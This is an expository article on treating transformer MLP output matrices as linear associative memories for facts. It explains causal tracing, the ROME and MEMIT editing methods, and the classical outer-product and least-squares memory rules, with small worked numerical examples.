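# Linear associative memory as a model of how transformer MLPs store facts

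## The claim that an MLP's output matrix stores facts

A linear associative memory is a matrix that stores pairs of vectors, each consisting of a key and a value. Multiplying the matrix by a key produces the paired value, or something close to it. Teuvo Kohonen, James Anderson and others worked out the idea in the early 1970s. Since 2022, an influential line of research has applied it to transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all large language models. On this account, one matrix in a transformer layer is such a memory, with the names of things as keys and facts about them as values.

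The research began with the observation that OpenAI's GPT models complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle" without looking anything up. The answer comes from the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. The open question is which weights hold it and in what form.

### Facts, positions and layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). To test whether a model has the fact, they turn the subject and relation into a prompt and check whether the model continues with the object. This narrow notion of a fact leaves out logical, spatial and numerical knowledge. It also has a direction, as they found that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the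 Space Needle" need separate edits.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In "LGA 775 is created by" (the answer is Intel), an example from *InversionView* (2024), the subject's last token is just "75". At every token position the model keeps a running vector, which the literature calls the hidden state or the residual stream. The vector starts out representing the token and its place in the text, and each layer then adds two things to it:

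new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier positions, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the running vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Layers only add to this vector, so any fact an MLP retrieves enters as one term in a long sum.

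In GPT-style models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the subject's last token is the first position with access to the whole name. Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's tokens so that the model tended to stop predicting the right answer, then restored single internal states to see which ones brought it back. Across 1,000 facts, restoring an MLP output at the subject's last token raised the probability of the right answer by an average of up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at the same token. They proposed that middle-layer MLPs take in an encoding of the subject and output its properties, which attention in higher layers then copies to the end of the prompt.

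In the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the relation comes after the token "Needle". The key at that token therefore cannot depend on the relation, so the value has to carry the city along with the height, the opening year and whatever else a prompt might go on to ask about. The memory maps a subject to a set of attributes, and a single triple records only one of them.

### Inside the MLP

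An MLP consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them:

output = W σ(W_in γ(x))

Here x is the running vector, and γ is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and rescales them. W_in is the first matrix, and σ is a fixed function that acts on each entry separately. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) states that σ in GPT-2 is the GELU. This function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The result of σ is the hidden vector. The second matrix, W, is the output matrix, which papers also call W_proj, W_out or the down-projection. The formula omits constant bias terms, as most papers do.

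Much of the early work used GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It has 48 layers and a running vector of 1,600 entries, according to *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024). Its hidden vector is four times as long (Mintlify, *model params*), with 6,400 entries. W therefore has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, or 10.24 million numbers. The 48 output matrices together make up about a third of the model's parameters.

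Newer models mostly use a gated MLP, in which the hidden vector is the entry-by-entry product of two different projections of the input. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) write out the formula for this version, which still ends by multiplying the hidden vector by W. Any nonlinear operations happen before this multiplication. The multiplication itself is linear, which is why a linear memory is a candidate model for it.

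### Two readings of "key-value memory"

Two different accounts of the MLP are both called key-value memory, and a small example helps tell them apart. Multiplying a matrix by a vector adds up the matrix's columns, each weighted by the matching entry of the vector. Suppose the hidden vector has three entries, the output has two, and the columns of the output matrix W are (1, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). A hidden vector of (2, 0, 1) then gives 2·(1, 0) + 0·(0, 3) + 1·(1, 1) = (3, 1).

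In the per-neuron reading, this MLP holds three memories, one for each hidden unit. A unit's key is its row of W_in, its value is its column of W, and its entry in the hidden vector measures how strongly the input fits the key. Two units are active here, so the output is a weighted sum of their values.

In the distributed reading, the whole hidden vector (2, 0, 1) is one key and the whole output (3, 1) is its value.

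*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) popularized the per-neuron reading. Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer language model with 4,096 hidden units per layer, sampled 160 units, and had graduate students look at the 25 stretches of training text that activated each unit most. The students found at least one pattern for every unit. A unit in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television shows. The columns of W were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues treated each column as a prediction of the next word and compared its top word with the word that followed the text that activated the unit most. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

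They also found that a typical input activates between 10% and 50% of a layer's units, and that in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differs from every column's top prediction. So a layer usually combines hundreds of columns to produce a prediction that no single column contains.

In the distributed reading, the memory returns that assembled answer. Meng and colleagues adopt this reading in their paper on locating facts, and note that it "differs from Geva et al.'s per-neuron view." W_in no longer stores keys, but helps turn the running vector into a key. Each memory is a rank-one matrix (a column vector times a row vector) with the same shape as W. It can spread over all 10.24 million entries, overlapping every other memory. GPT-2 XL has exactly 6,400 memories per layer in the per-neuron reading, but in the distributed reading the number of key-value pairs that fit depends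 on how much error one will accept.

Neither reading refers to the keys and values of attention. In *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish attention's memory from the MLP's by how long each lasts. Attention builds its key-value pairs from the current text and discards them afterwards, while the MLP's memory is stored in the weights and normally doesn't change after training.

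Both readings are arithmetically correct because they describe the same product. They differ over which parts of it are meaningful, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) compared single columns with whole MLP outputs in GPT-2 by listing the words each one promotes most. Excluding function words and punctuation, annotators could tie 36.7% of the columns' words to a recognisable concept, but only 11.8% of the whole outputs' words, less than the 16% for random vectors. This seems to count against treating the whole output as a meaningful value, but the outputs came from a random sample, while the distributed reading's claim is about the last tokens of subjects.

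*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) relies on the per-neuron reading to trace arithmetic in Llama-3 models.

Editing experiments also give mixed evidence. Meng and colleagues used a per-neuron editing method on GPT-2 XL to try to make a false object more probable than the true one. It succeeded in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% for the unedited model and 100% for their own rank-one edit. But Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, wrote a new association into one spare unit of a small GPT-2-style model, raising the target word from rank 578 to rank 1. This did about a fortieth of the damage that a rank-one edit did in getting its target only into the top ten. These results conflict less than they appear to, because writing to a spare unit doesn't require knowing where the model stores its existing facts.

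### Three claims of rising strength

The sentence "the output matrix is a linear associative memory" can mean at least three things, and papers slide between them.

1. The any-matrix claim: any matrix can serve as a memory for some set of pairs.
2. The writing claim: the classical rule for adding a pair to a linear memory works on W, and the rest of the model then uses the new pair.
3. The least-squares assumption: training itself has stored subjects and their attributes in W, and has left W as the matrix that recalls those pairs with the smallest total squared error.

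Any matrix W can be described as a linear associative memory. For any set of keys, W "stores" pairs in which each key's value is the product of W and that key. This follows from algebra alone, so it is as true of a random matrix as of a trained one. The per-neuron reading, in which each neuron's value is its column of W, is the special case where each key is a hidden vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

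*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) similarly points out that gradient descent changes a linear layer by adding outer products, so the trained layer equals its starting matrix plus a key-value store with one entry per training input. However, the values in that store are error signals. They record how the layer's output needed to change to reduce the loss at that moment in training, so we shouldn't expect one of them to represent an answer such as "Seattle".

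Any matrix can be described as an associative memory, so an appealing interpretation of one is weak evidence about what training put there. As a control, Ye and colleagues compared Gemma-2 2B with a version that had random weights. Simple classifiers that used the hidden units predicted properties of text, such as sentiment, with an accuracy of 0.83 for the trained model and 0.80 for the random one.

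The writing claim is empirical and rests mainly on two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced ROME, and *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended it to MEMIT, which can insert thousands of facts at once. Both methods compute a key for the subject, search for a value that makes the model produce the new object, and add a correction to W that associates the key with that value. An edited model should be able to use the new fact, not just repeat it. The ROME project page gives the example of moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The edited model should then give suitable directions to the tower from Berlin and leave other tourist attractions where they were.

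The least-squares assumption is about what training did before any editing. The MEMIT paper introduces it as a supposition: "Suppose that pre-training sets a transformer MLP's weights to the optimal solution". *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still assumes this when deriving the MEMIT update. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a layer that stores pairs as holding the weights that minimise squared recall error, without presenting this as an assumption.

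There is reason to doubt that W minimises a squared error over stored facts, because pretraining optimises next-token prediction. The training objective includes no list of subjects with the correct value vector for each, so that squared error never appears in it. The list can't be recovered after training either. The MEMIT paper acknowledges this about the original keys and values, and instead uses a statistic estimated from a sample of the layer's inputs. Defining the values as whatever W returns would make the error zero for every possible W, which reduces the assumption to the any-matrix claim. Testing the assumption therefore requires values specified independently of W.

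Successful edits do not prove the least-squares assumption, even though the formulas in ROME and MEMIT were derived from it. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) recasts both methods as a balance between preserving what a layer already does and memorising something new. If an editor fits one new pair while changing the layer's present outputs as little as possible, measured by squared error, the result is the same correction as in ROME, whatever those outputs mean and however training produced them. The writing claim can therefore be true of a matrix that was never a least-squares memory of facts.

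Meng and colleagues say on their project page that they want to locate facts in order to understand opaque networks and to repair models that are wrong or biased or that contain private information. Both tasks would reduce to linear algebra if the stronger claim also held and W were a least-squares memory of subjects and attributes. One could compute the key for a person's name, multiply it by W, and decode what the layer holds about that person. One could replace a single fact and predict, from the overlap between keys, which other facts the change would disturb. An auditor could check whether a deletion had removed a pair or merely hidden it. If only the writing claim holds, an editor can still change what the model answers about the Space Needle, but has no grounds for saying that the vector the edit replaced was the model's record of Seattle.

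## Storing and recalling pairs with a single matrix

Two classical methods store a list of key-value pairs in a single matrix. The simpler one takes the outer product of each value with its key and adds up the results. The other finds the matrix that recalls the list with the smallest total squared error, and ROME and MEMIT derive their formulas from it. Both methods give the same matrix if the keys all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Otherwise, their recall errors generally differ.

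An example small enough to check by hand shows how. Let the keys for the Space Needle and the Eiffel Tower be

k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8).

Both keys have length 1, and their overlap, or dot product, is 1·0.6 + 0·0.8 = 0.6. The values have three entries, for Seattle, Paris and Rome, so v₁ = (1, 0, 0) stands for Seattle and v₂ = (0, 1, 0) for Paris. Rome has no key yet. Each entry of a recalled vector is a score for one city. In a transformer, no single entry of a value would represent Seattle. The recall formulas hold for any values, but the scores are this easy to read only because the three values are at right angles.

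### Adding up outer products

The outer product of a value v and a key k is the matrix vkᵀ, where ᵀ turns the column k into a row. Its entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of v times the j-th entry of k. Multiplying this matrix by k gives v(kᵀk), which is v times the squared length of k, so a matrix that stores a single pair recalls the value exactly except for its scale.

To store several pairs, add their matrices:

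W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Multiplying W by one of the stored keys, k_j, then gives

W k_j = |k_j|² v_j + the sum, over every other pair i, of (k_i · k_j) v_i.

The first term is the wanted value times the squared length of k_j. The remaining terms are interference, and each is another stored value times the dot product of its key with k_j.

In the example, the rows of W for Seattle, Paris and Rome are (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0). Multiplying W by the Space Needle's key gives (1, 0.6, 0), and multiplying it by the Eiffel Tower's key gives (0.6, 1, 0). The right city gets the highest score both times, but each result also includes 0.6 times the other landmark's value.

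Key length also matters, because a long stored key can outweigh the correct one when the two point in similar directions. If k₂ were three times as long, at (1.8, 2.4), the Space Needle's key would give Seattle a score of 1 and Paris a score of 1.8.

The memory can also work from part of a key, if that part is enough to distinguish it from the other keys. If only the second entry of k₂ is known, the key becomes (0, 0.8), and the scores are 0 for Seattle and 0.64 for Paris. If only the first entry is known, the key becomes (0.6, 0), and Seattle scores higher than Paris, 0.6 to 0.36, because (0.6, 0) points in the same direction as the Space Needle's key.

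### From switches to sums of products

Storing associations at the crossings of a grid goes back at least to Karl Steinbuch's *Lernmatrix* ("learning matrix") of 1961. ZKM, a museum in Karlsruhe, describes a working example from 1969. Photocells read the five vowels in upper and lower case, and a matrix of two hundred relays learned to recognise them.

*Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins, 1969) proposed grids of this sort as an alternative to the hologram, which some researchers then favoured as a model of how the brain spreads one memory over many cells. *Models of Distributed Associative Memory* (Willshaw, 1971) worked out the properties of the 1969 paper's "associative net", in which input lines cross output lines with an on/off switch at every crossing. Storing a pair means sending pulses down the key's input lines and the value's output lines.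 Wherever two active lines cross, the switch turns on and stays on. During recall, only the key's lines carry pulses, and an output line fires if it receives a pulse from every one of them.

A paper in the thesis illustrates this with eight input lines, eight output lines and four stored pairs, each linking three input lines to three output lines. Storing the pairs turns on 32 of the 64 switches. Three of the four keys then return only the correct output lines. The fourth key, on input lines 1, 2 and 3, should set off output lines 4, 6 and 7, but it also sets off output line 3, because two other pairs together turned on all three switches connecting those input lines to it.

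Apart from such coincidences, the threshold removes all interference, so the net stores information efficiently. Willshaw calculated that a large net could hold up to 0.69 bits per switch. A net with a million input lines, a million output lines and 20 active lines per pattern could store about 1.7 billion pairs. But to keep working after half of its closed switches had failed, the same net would need 84 active lines per pattern and could store only 39 million pairs.

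Willshaw also analysed linear memories, which have no thresholds, and concluded that only the non-linear designs performed well. This matters here because nothing inside the MLP corrects the result after the multiplication by W.

Kohonen's *Correlation Matrix Memories* (1972) credits both Steinbuch and Willshaw's group, and replaces their on/off switches with numbers. Each memory element connects one entry of the key to one entry of the value. Under the outer-product rule, storing a pair adds the product of those two entries to the element. A switch records only that two lines were once active together, while Kohonen's element adds up every such event, with its strength and sign. This makes recall linear, so the interference, which Kohonen calls crosstalk, has an exact formula.

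Much of Kohonen's paper is about storing only some of the matrix's elements, because a complete matrix has one for every combination of a key entry and a value entry and soon becomes impractically large. Kohonen showed that a random sample of the elements is enough. For a single stored pair whose key entries are all +1 or −1, keeping the random error in each recalled entry to 10% takes about 100 elements per value entry, however long the key is. If 80% of the key's entries are zero, it takes about 500, because most of the sampled elements then contribute nothing.

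Kohonen tested this in a simulation with 140 input elements, arranged as a small picture, and 4,000 memory elements, each connected to two inputs at random. A complete matrix would have had 140 × 140 = 19,600 entries, nearly half of them duplicates because of symmetry. The memory was autoassociative, with each picture serving as both key and value, so part of a picture could recall the rest. Kohonen stored two pictures superimposed and then presented a part of each. The memory reconstructed both, with some gaps that Kohonen attributed to the missing connections. A third key, unrelated to either picture, produced only a little crosstalk. The simulation shows that superimposed storage and random wiring can work, but two pictures are too few to show much about the capacity of such a memory.

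### Anderson's parallel model

In the same year, *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory* (Anderson, 1972) reached the same rule from neurophysiology. In this model, one group of neurons projects to another, and a memory "trace" is the pattern of activity across a whole group. The connection strengths form a matrix that is the sum of one matrix per associated pair of traces.

Anderson also gave a reason for using products. Suppose the memory may record any vector h in place of the key k. It should respond strongly when k is presented again and weakly to everything else. If the stored traces are uncorrelated, the average noise depends only on the length of h, so the best h of a given length points in the same direction as k. Each connection should therefore change in proportion to the activity of the sending neuron times the activity of the receiving one. Both activities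 are available at the connection, so the update needs no information from the rest of the network.

Under the same assumption, if each receiving neuron has M inputs and the memory holds K pairs, the interference in a recalled trace has on average K/M times the power (squared length) of the wanted trace. With 1,000 inputs and 100 pairs, the interference has a tenth of the power of the signal. Recognising a trace as familiar is much easier than recalling one. To recognise traces, Anderson's memory associates each trace with itself and measures how well the output matches the input. This pools the evidence from all N receiving neurons, which raises the signal-to-noise ratio from M/K to MN/K.

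These results depend on the traces being uncorrelated. Anderson also assumed that the entries of a trace average zero, which real firing rates can't do because they are never negative. He therefore defined activity as the deviation from each neuron's resting rate. An MLP may not have such a correction. Since the GELU maps large negative numbers to almost zero, hidden vectors may well share a positive average, which would make them all overlap.

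Small overlaps between keys add up when an outer-product memory stores many pairs. Suppose a memory stores 1,000 keys of length 1, where any two keys have a dot product of 0.1, and their values are orthogonal vectors of length 1. Looking up one key returns its value with weight 1 and each of the 999 other values with weight 0.1. Together, these weighted values form an interference vector of length 0.1 × √999, or about 3.2. The interference is about three times as long as the correct value, but the correct value still has the largest dot product with the output.

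### The least-squares memory

Kohonen, Oja and Lehtiö (1981), in *Storage and Processing of Information in Distributed Associative Memory Systems*, state a theorem about when a different matrix can remove the crosstalk. If the keys are linearly independent, meaning that no key is a weighted sum of the others, some matrix recalls every pair exactly, even if the keys are not at right angles. If the keys are not linearly independent, there is still a matrix that minimizes the total squared error in recall.

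To find that matrix, write the total squared error as the sum of |W k_i − v_i|² over all the pairs. At the minimum, no small change to W can reduce this sum. Changing W by a small matrix D changes the sum by about twice the total of (W k_i − v_i) · (D k_i). For that to be zero whatever D is, the errors times their keys must cancel:

the sum of (W k_i − v_i) k_iᵀ = 0.

Now collect the keys as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of a matrix V. The condition becomes the normal equation

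W C = V Kᵀ, where C = K Kᵀ.

The right-hand side is just the outer-product memory. C is the key covariance, the sum of each key times its own transpose, without subtracting the mean. If C has an inverse, the least-squares memory is

W = V Kᵀ C⁻¹.

So it is the outer-product memory with a correction for how the keys overlap.

For the two keys in the example, C has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). The corrected row for Seattle is (1, −0.75), and the row for Paris is (0, 1.25). Multiplying these rows by k₁ gives 1 for Seattle and 0 for Paris. Multiplying them by k₂ gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for Seattle and 1 for Paris, so each key returns exactly its own city.

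If there are fewer keys than dimensions, C has no inverse and many matrices fit equally well. For example, if only k₁ = (1, 0) is stored, the second column of W could be anything, because Wk₁ multiplies that column by zero. The usual choice is W = V K⁺, where K⁺ is the pseudoinverse of K. Of all the matrices with the smallest error, this one has the smallest sum of squared entries, so in the example its second column is zero.

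Kohonen, Oja and Lehtiö demonstrated the method on pictures of ten people, each photographed from five angles. The keys were the pictures, and each person's value was a vector with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere. They presented pictures from an angle that the memory had not stored. In the two cases they show, the largest entry of the output identified the right person. In another demonstration, they stored 100 pictures of faces autoassociatively, and the memory approximately restored one picture from an incomplete version and another from a noisy version.

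Exact recall makes the scores more sensitive to noise in the keys. The row for Seattle has to give 0 with k₂ and 1 with k₁, so it must tilt away from k₂ and become longer. The rows for Seattle and Paris each have length 1.25, compared with 1 in the outer-product memory, so random noise in a key causes 25% more noise in each score. The effect is larger when the keys are more alike, because telling them apart requires magnifying the small difference between them, which also magnifies any noise in the same direction. For two keys of length 1 with overlap c, the row length is 1/√(1 − c²), which reaches about 7 when c is 0.99.

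Least squares makes the recalled value cleaner, but it makes the choice between the two cities neither more nor less robust to disturbances of the key. The matrix's rows are longer, but the gap between the right and wrong scores has also grown, from 0.4 to 1. Under either rule, a disturbance of k₂ must have a length of at least 0.447, half the distance between the two keys, before Seattle overtakes Paris.

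### Whitening the keys

Another way to see what C⁻¹ does is to split it in half. Let C^(−1/2) be the symmetric matrix that gives C⁻¹ when multiplied by itself. When a key k comes in, the least-squares memory returns each stored value v_i with the weight

k_iᵀ C⁻¹ k = (C^(−1/2) k_i) · (C^(−1/2) k).

This is the dot product of two keys after both are multiplied by C^(−1/2). That multiplication, called whitening, shrinks directions in which the stored keys are large or concentrated and stretches directions in which few keys have a large component, so that the key covariance becomes the identity matrix. A least-squares memory is therefore an outer-product memory for whitened keys.

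In the two-key example, whitening turns k₁ and k₂ into keys of length 1 at right angles, so the leak disappears. If the thousand keys that overlap by 0.1 are linearly independent, least squares recalls all of them exactly too, and the rows it uses in place of the original keys are only about 5% longer. Nearly all of the interference among these keys came from one direction that they all share, and shrinking a single direction adds little to the length of the rows.

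Whitening also shows that Anderson's argument for products stops applying once the keys are correlated. The vector to record for k_i is then C⁻¹k_i, which can point in quite a different direction from k_i. For the Space Needle, it is (1, −0.75) instead of (1, 0).

Kohonen, Oja and Lehtiö suggest that a nervous system might do something similar before storing anything. When active neurons inhibit their neighbours, mainly the differences between each part of a typical picture and its surroundings remain. They report that this brings pictures fairly close to being at right angles to each other, and that the simple product rule then works well.

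### More keys than dimensions

Now add the Colosseum, with the key k₃ = (0, 1) and the value v₃ = (0, 0, 1) for Rome. There are now three keys with only two entries each, so they cannot be independent. In fact k₂ = 0.6 k₁ + 0.8 k₃, and any matrix at all must obey

W k₂ = 0.6 W k₁ + 0.8 W k₃.

A matrix that recalled Seattle and Rome exactly would have to return (0.6, 0, 0.8) for the Eiffel Tower. Paris would score 0 and Rome would score highest, so the recalled city would be Rome.

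Least squares spreads the error over all three pairs instead. The new key covariance has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 1.64), and the rows of the least-squares memory for Seattle, Paris and Rome become (0.82, −0.24), (0.30, 0.40) and (−0.24, 0.68). The two memories now give these scores, with the cities in the same order:

| Key | Right city | Outer-product scores | Margin | Least-squares scores | Margin |
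|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ = (1, 0) | Seattle | (1, 0.6, 0) | 0.40 | (0.82, 0.30, −0.24) | 0.52 |
| k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) | Paris | (0.6, 1, 0.8) | 0.20 | (0.30, 0.50, 0.40) | 0.10 |
| k₃ = (0, 1) | Rome | (0, 0.8, 1) | 0.20 | (−0.24, 0.40, 0.68) | 0.28 |

Recall is never exact under either rule, but the right city has the highest score every time. The margin is that score minus the second-highest score.

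Whitening explains the low scores in the middle row. The stored keys cluster around the direction of k₂, so whitening shrinks that direction. The squared length of k₂ falls from 1 to 0.50, while those of k₁ and k₃ fall only to 0.82 and 0.68. Each key's squared length is also the score for its own city.

Least squares minimizes total squared error, and its total is 1, compared with 2 for the outer products. Part of that difference is due to scale. Kohonen's original formula multiplies the whole matrix by a constant, and setting that constant to 0.6 here reduces the outer-product error to 1.2 without changing the order of any scores.

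### Exact recall and top-choice recall

Exact recall returns the stored value itself, while top-choice recall only requires the correct value to score higher than the other candidates. Kohonen's 1972 paper already includes a version of top-choice recall for classifying patterns. Each class has its own output element, and the memory selects the class whose element has the largest output.

Least squares minimises the distance between the recalled and stored values, but it doesn't maximise the margin. In the example, its smallest margin is 0.10, half that of the outer-product rule. Raw margins depend on the scale of the matrix, so a fairer comparison is the smallest change to a key that changes the answer. For the Eiffel Tower's key, a change of length 0.16 is enough to recall Rome under least squares, compared with 0.32 under the outer-product rule.

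The outer-product rule does well here because it returns the city whose stored key is nearest to the incoming key. Each city has its own entry, and its score is the overlap between the incoming key and that city's stored key. When all the stored keys have the same length, the nearest one has the largest overlap. The border between two cities then runs exactly halfway between their keys, and no other rule could place it farther from both. Least squares moves the borders because the keys no longer have the same length after whitening, and the borders shift towards keys in crowded directions.

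The least-squares memory has the smallest possible squared error, but it can still return the wrong city for a pair it has stored. If the Colosseum's key is moved from (0, 1) to (0.96, 0.28), close to the Space Needle's, and the least-squares memory is recomputed, the Colosseum's key scores 0.41 for Rome, the correct city, and 0.45 for Seattle. The simpler outer-product memory still gives the right answer, with scores of 1 for Rome and 0.96 for Seattle.

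This advantage requires keys of equal length, and values that are equal in length and at right angles to each other. With the long key from earlier, (1.8, 2.4), the outer-product memory returned Paris for the Space Needle, whereas least squares would have recalled both pairs exactly. If values overlap, similar stored values can also add to a candidate's score, so the nearest key no longer determines the outcome.

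It is unclear which kind of recall a transformer needs. To continue a sentence with "Seattle", the model only needs to give that word the highest final score. But interference enters the residual stream along with the wanted value, and if that value leads only narrowly within one layer, the other layers' outputs may erase the lead. A value that encodes several attributes must also be recalled accurately enough for later layers to extract each one.

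### Choosing between the two rules

The main advantage of outer products is that they make storing pairs easy. Each pair needs to appear only once. Storing it changes each entry of the matrix by the product of two numbers, whatever else the memory contains, and the order of the pairs makes no difference. Adding the Colosseum to the example did not change the outer-product rows for Seattle and Paris.

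The least-squares rows changed. The row for Seattle went from (1, −0.75) to (0.82, −0.24), although nothing about the Space Needle had changed. The best way to store one pair depends on all the other keys, so a least-squares memory needs some record of them. The matrix C is enough, but for one layer of GPT-2 XL, where keys have 6,400 entries, C has about 41 million entries, four times as many as W.

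The outer-product matrix can be improved in steps toward the least-squares matrix. Kohonen, Oja and Lehtiö show that, for autoassociative memories, the outer-product matrix is, up to a constant, the first term of an infinite series that sums to the least-squares matrix. The same algebra works when keys and values differ, and it is equivalent to repeatedly correcting recall errors. The matrix starts at zero. Each pass through the pairs compares the recalled values with the correct ones and adds a fraction of the outer product of each error with its key. On the first pass every recalled value is zero, so the result is a scaled-down outer-product matrix. Each later pass removes some of the remaining error.

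With three keys and a fraction of one half, the Space Needle's score for Seattle is 0.50 after one pass, 0.66 after two and 0.74 after three, and it approaches 0.82 with more passes. Reducing the error therefore requires repeated access to the pairs, including the correct values. More passes don't increase the smallest margin in the example, between Paris and Rome for the Eiffel Tower. It stays at 0.10 throughout, the same as in the outer-product memory at the scale of the first pass.

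However long it is trained, a matrix can exactly recall arbitrary values for at most as many independent keys as a key has entries. For W in GPT-2 XL, that is 6,400 keys per layer. The outer-product rule reaches this limit only if all the keys are at right angles to one another. Any further key is a weighted sum of earlier ones, so the matrix must return the same weighted sum of their values, even if that is the wrong answer. Top-choice recall has no such limit. The example fits three cities into keys with two entries, and an outer-product memory could keep adding keys of length 1 around the circle, as long as each new value was at right angles to the others. The margins would shrink as the keys got closer together.

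## Reading keys and values out of a trained MLP

In the three landmarks, the matrix was computed from known keys and values, but in a trained transformer only the matrix W is known. To treat W as a memory, a researcher has to choose a layer and a token, read a key and a value there, and estimate the key covariance C. Later editing papers mostly follow the procedure that Meng and colleagues worked out on GPT-2 XL.

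### Choosing the layer and the token

Meng and colleagues chose the location using causal tracing. A clean run of the prompt first records every internal vector. A corrupted run then adds noise, with three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings, to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, the vectors that represent them on entry to the model. Further runs repeat the corruption but restore one clean vector, at one token and one layer, and let the later layers compute from there.

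Meng and colleagues used 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in clean runs and 8.47% in corrupted ones. They reported the difference, called the total effect, as 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the running vector at the subject's last token recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15 (counting from 0), compared with 6.6 points for restoring MLP outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

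The 6.6 points came from restoring the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers together, because restoring one layer's output generally had a negligible effect. The best results were around layer 17. W's output at any one layer is therefore probably only part of what the model retrieves about the Space Needle.

Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLPs add anything to a restored vector. They restored the running vector at one layer but held that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring a low layer then helped little, while restoring a high layer helped about as much as before. Freezing attention instead made no such difference. The low-layer vector seems to identify the subject without yet containing the answer in a usable form, and the middle MLPs seem to supply what is missing. They chose layer 18 for their edits because it is near the centre of the MLP effect and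 roughly where this change happens.

The recipe reads the key at the subject's last token, which is usually the decisive one but is the wrong one for some names. When the model named the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows". For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, it was "Mitsubishi".

Tracing also locates activity, which may not show where a fact is stored. An MLP output might restore the answer because W stores it, or because the layer transforms information already in the running vector. A strong trace also doesn't guarantee that a layer is a good one to edit, which matters for testing the least-squares assumption.

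### From a sentence to a key

To get a key for the Space Needle, one runs a text ending in that name through the model, stops at layer 18, and copies the hidden vector at "Needle". The recipe repeats this with different openings and takes the average:

k = (1/N) × the sum of k(x_j + s) over N openings.

Here s is the subject, x_j is a short random text that the model generated, and k(x_j + s) is the hidden vector at the last token of s when x_j comes before it. Meng and colleagues' main text describes 50 of these random texts, each 2 to 10 tokens long, but their implementation notes give 20, half with 5 tokens and half with 10.

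Averaging is necessary because "Needle" attends to everything before it, so different contexts give different hidden vectors. To estimate how much averaging should help, suppose every key is the sum of a stable part of length 1 and a context part of length 1, and the context parts are at right angles to the stable part and to one another. Two keys from different contexts then have a cosine similarity (their dot product after scaling both to length 1) of 0.5. Averaging 20 keys keeps the stable part and shrinks the context part to length 0.22, which raises the cosine similarity with a key from a new context to 0.69. Averaging 60 keys raises it only to 0.70.

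The measured results follow the same pattern. Meng and colleagues scored edits on whether they worked on the original prompt, worked on paraphrases, and left similar subjects unchanged. The combined score was 86.1 with no opening text and 89.2 with either 20 or 60 openings.

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, isolated the effect of averaging. They found that ROME's released code mixed averaged and unaveraged keys in one formula, so they wrote one version that used only averaged keys and another that used only unaveraged ones. In 5,000 separate edits of GPT-2 XL, the new object became more probable than the old one for 95.75% of reworded prompts with averaged keys and 88.67% with unaveraged keys. On the original prompt, averaged keys did slightly worse (98.98% compared with 99.68%). This is expected, because an average is close to many keys but doesn't exactly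 match any of them.

Averaging fails when the contexts fall into two distinct groups. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied edits that wrecked GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. In nearly all of these edits, the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, and these models give it a hidden vector quite unlike those of later tokens.

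ROME's released code whitens the averaged key and the key computed without any opening text, then divides by their dot product. In GPT-2 XL this dot product averaged 9.60 for ordinary subjects but 0.04 for the destructive cases, where dividing by such a small number made the changes to W very large.

Using averaged keys throughout kept the models intact, but most of the edits failed. In GPT-2 XL, only 5.19% worked on the original prompt, though all of them worked when Yang and colleagues put random text in front of it. The edits had stored the new fact under a key that the bare prompt doesn't produce. Llama and Mistral models avoid this problem because their tokenizers insert a start marker, so the subject never comes first. These models also broke when the marker was removed.

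### Whether the key contains the relation

A key can depend on the relation only if the relation comes before the subject, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is". Meng and colleagues' formula leaves out the words before the subject because it averages over texts that end with the bare subject. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* keeps those words by putting the random openings before the whole prompt. The two methods give the same key whenever the prompt starts with the subject.

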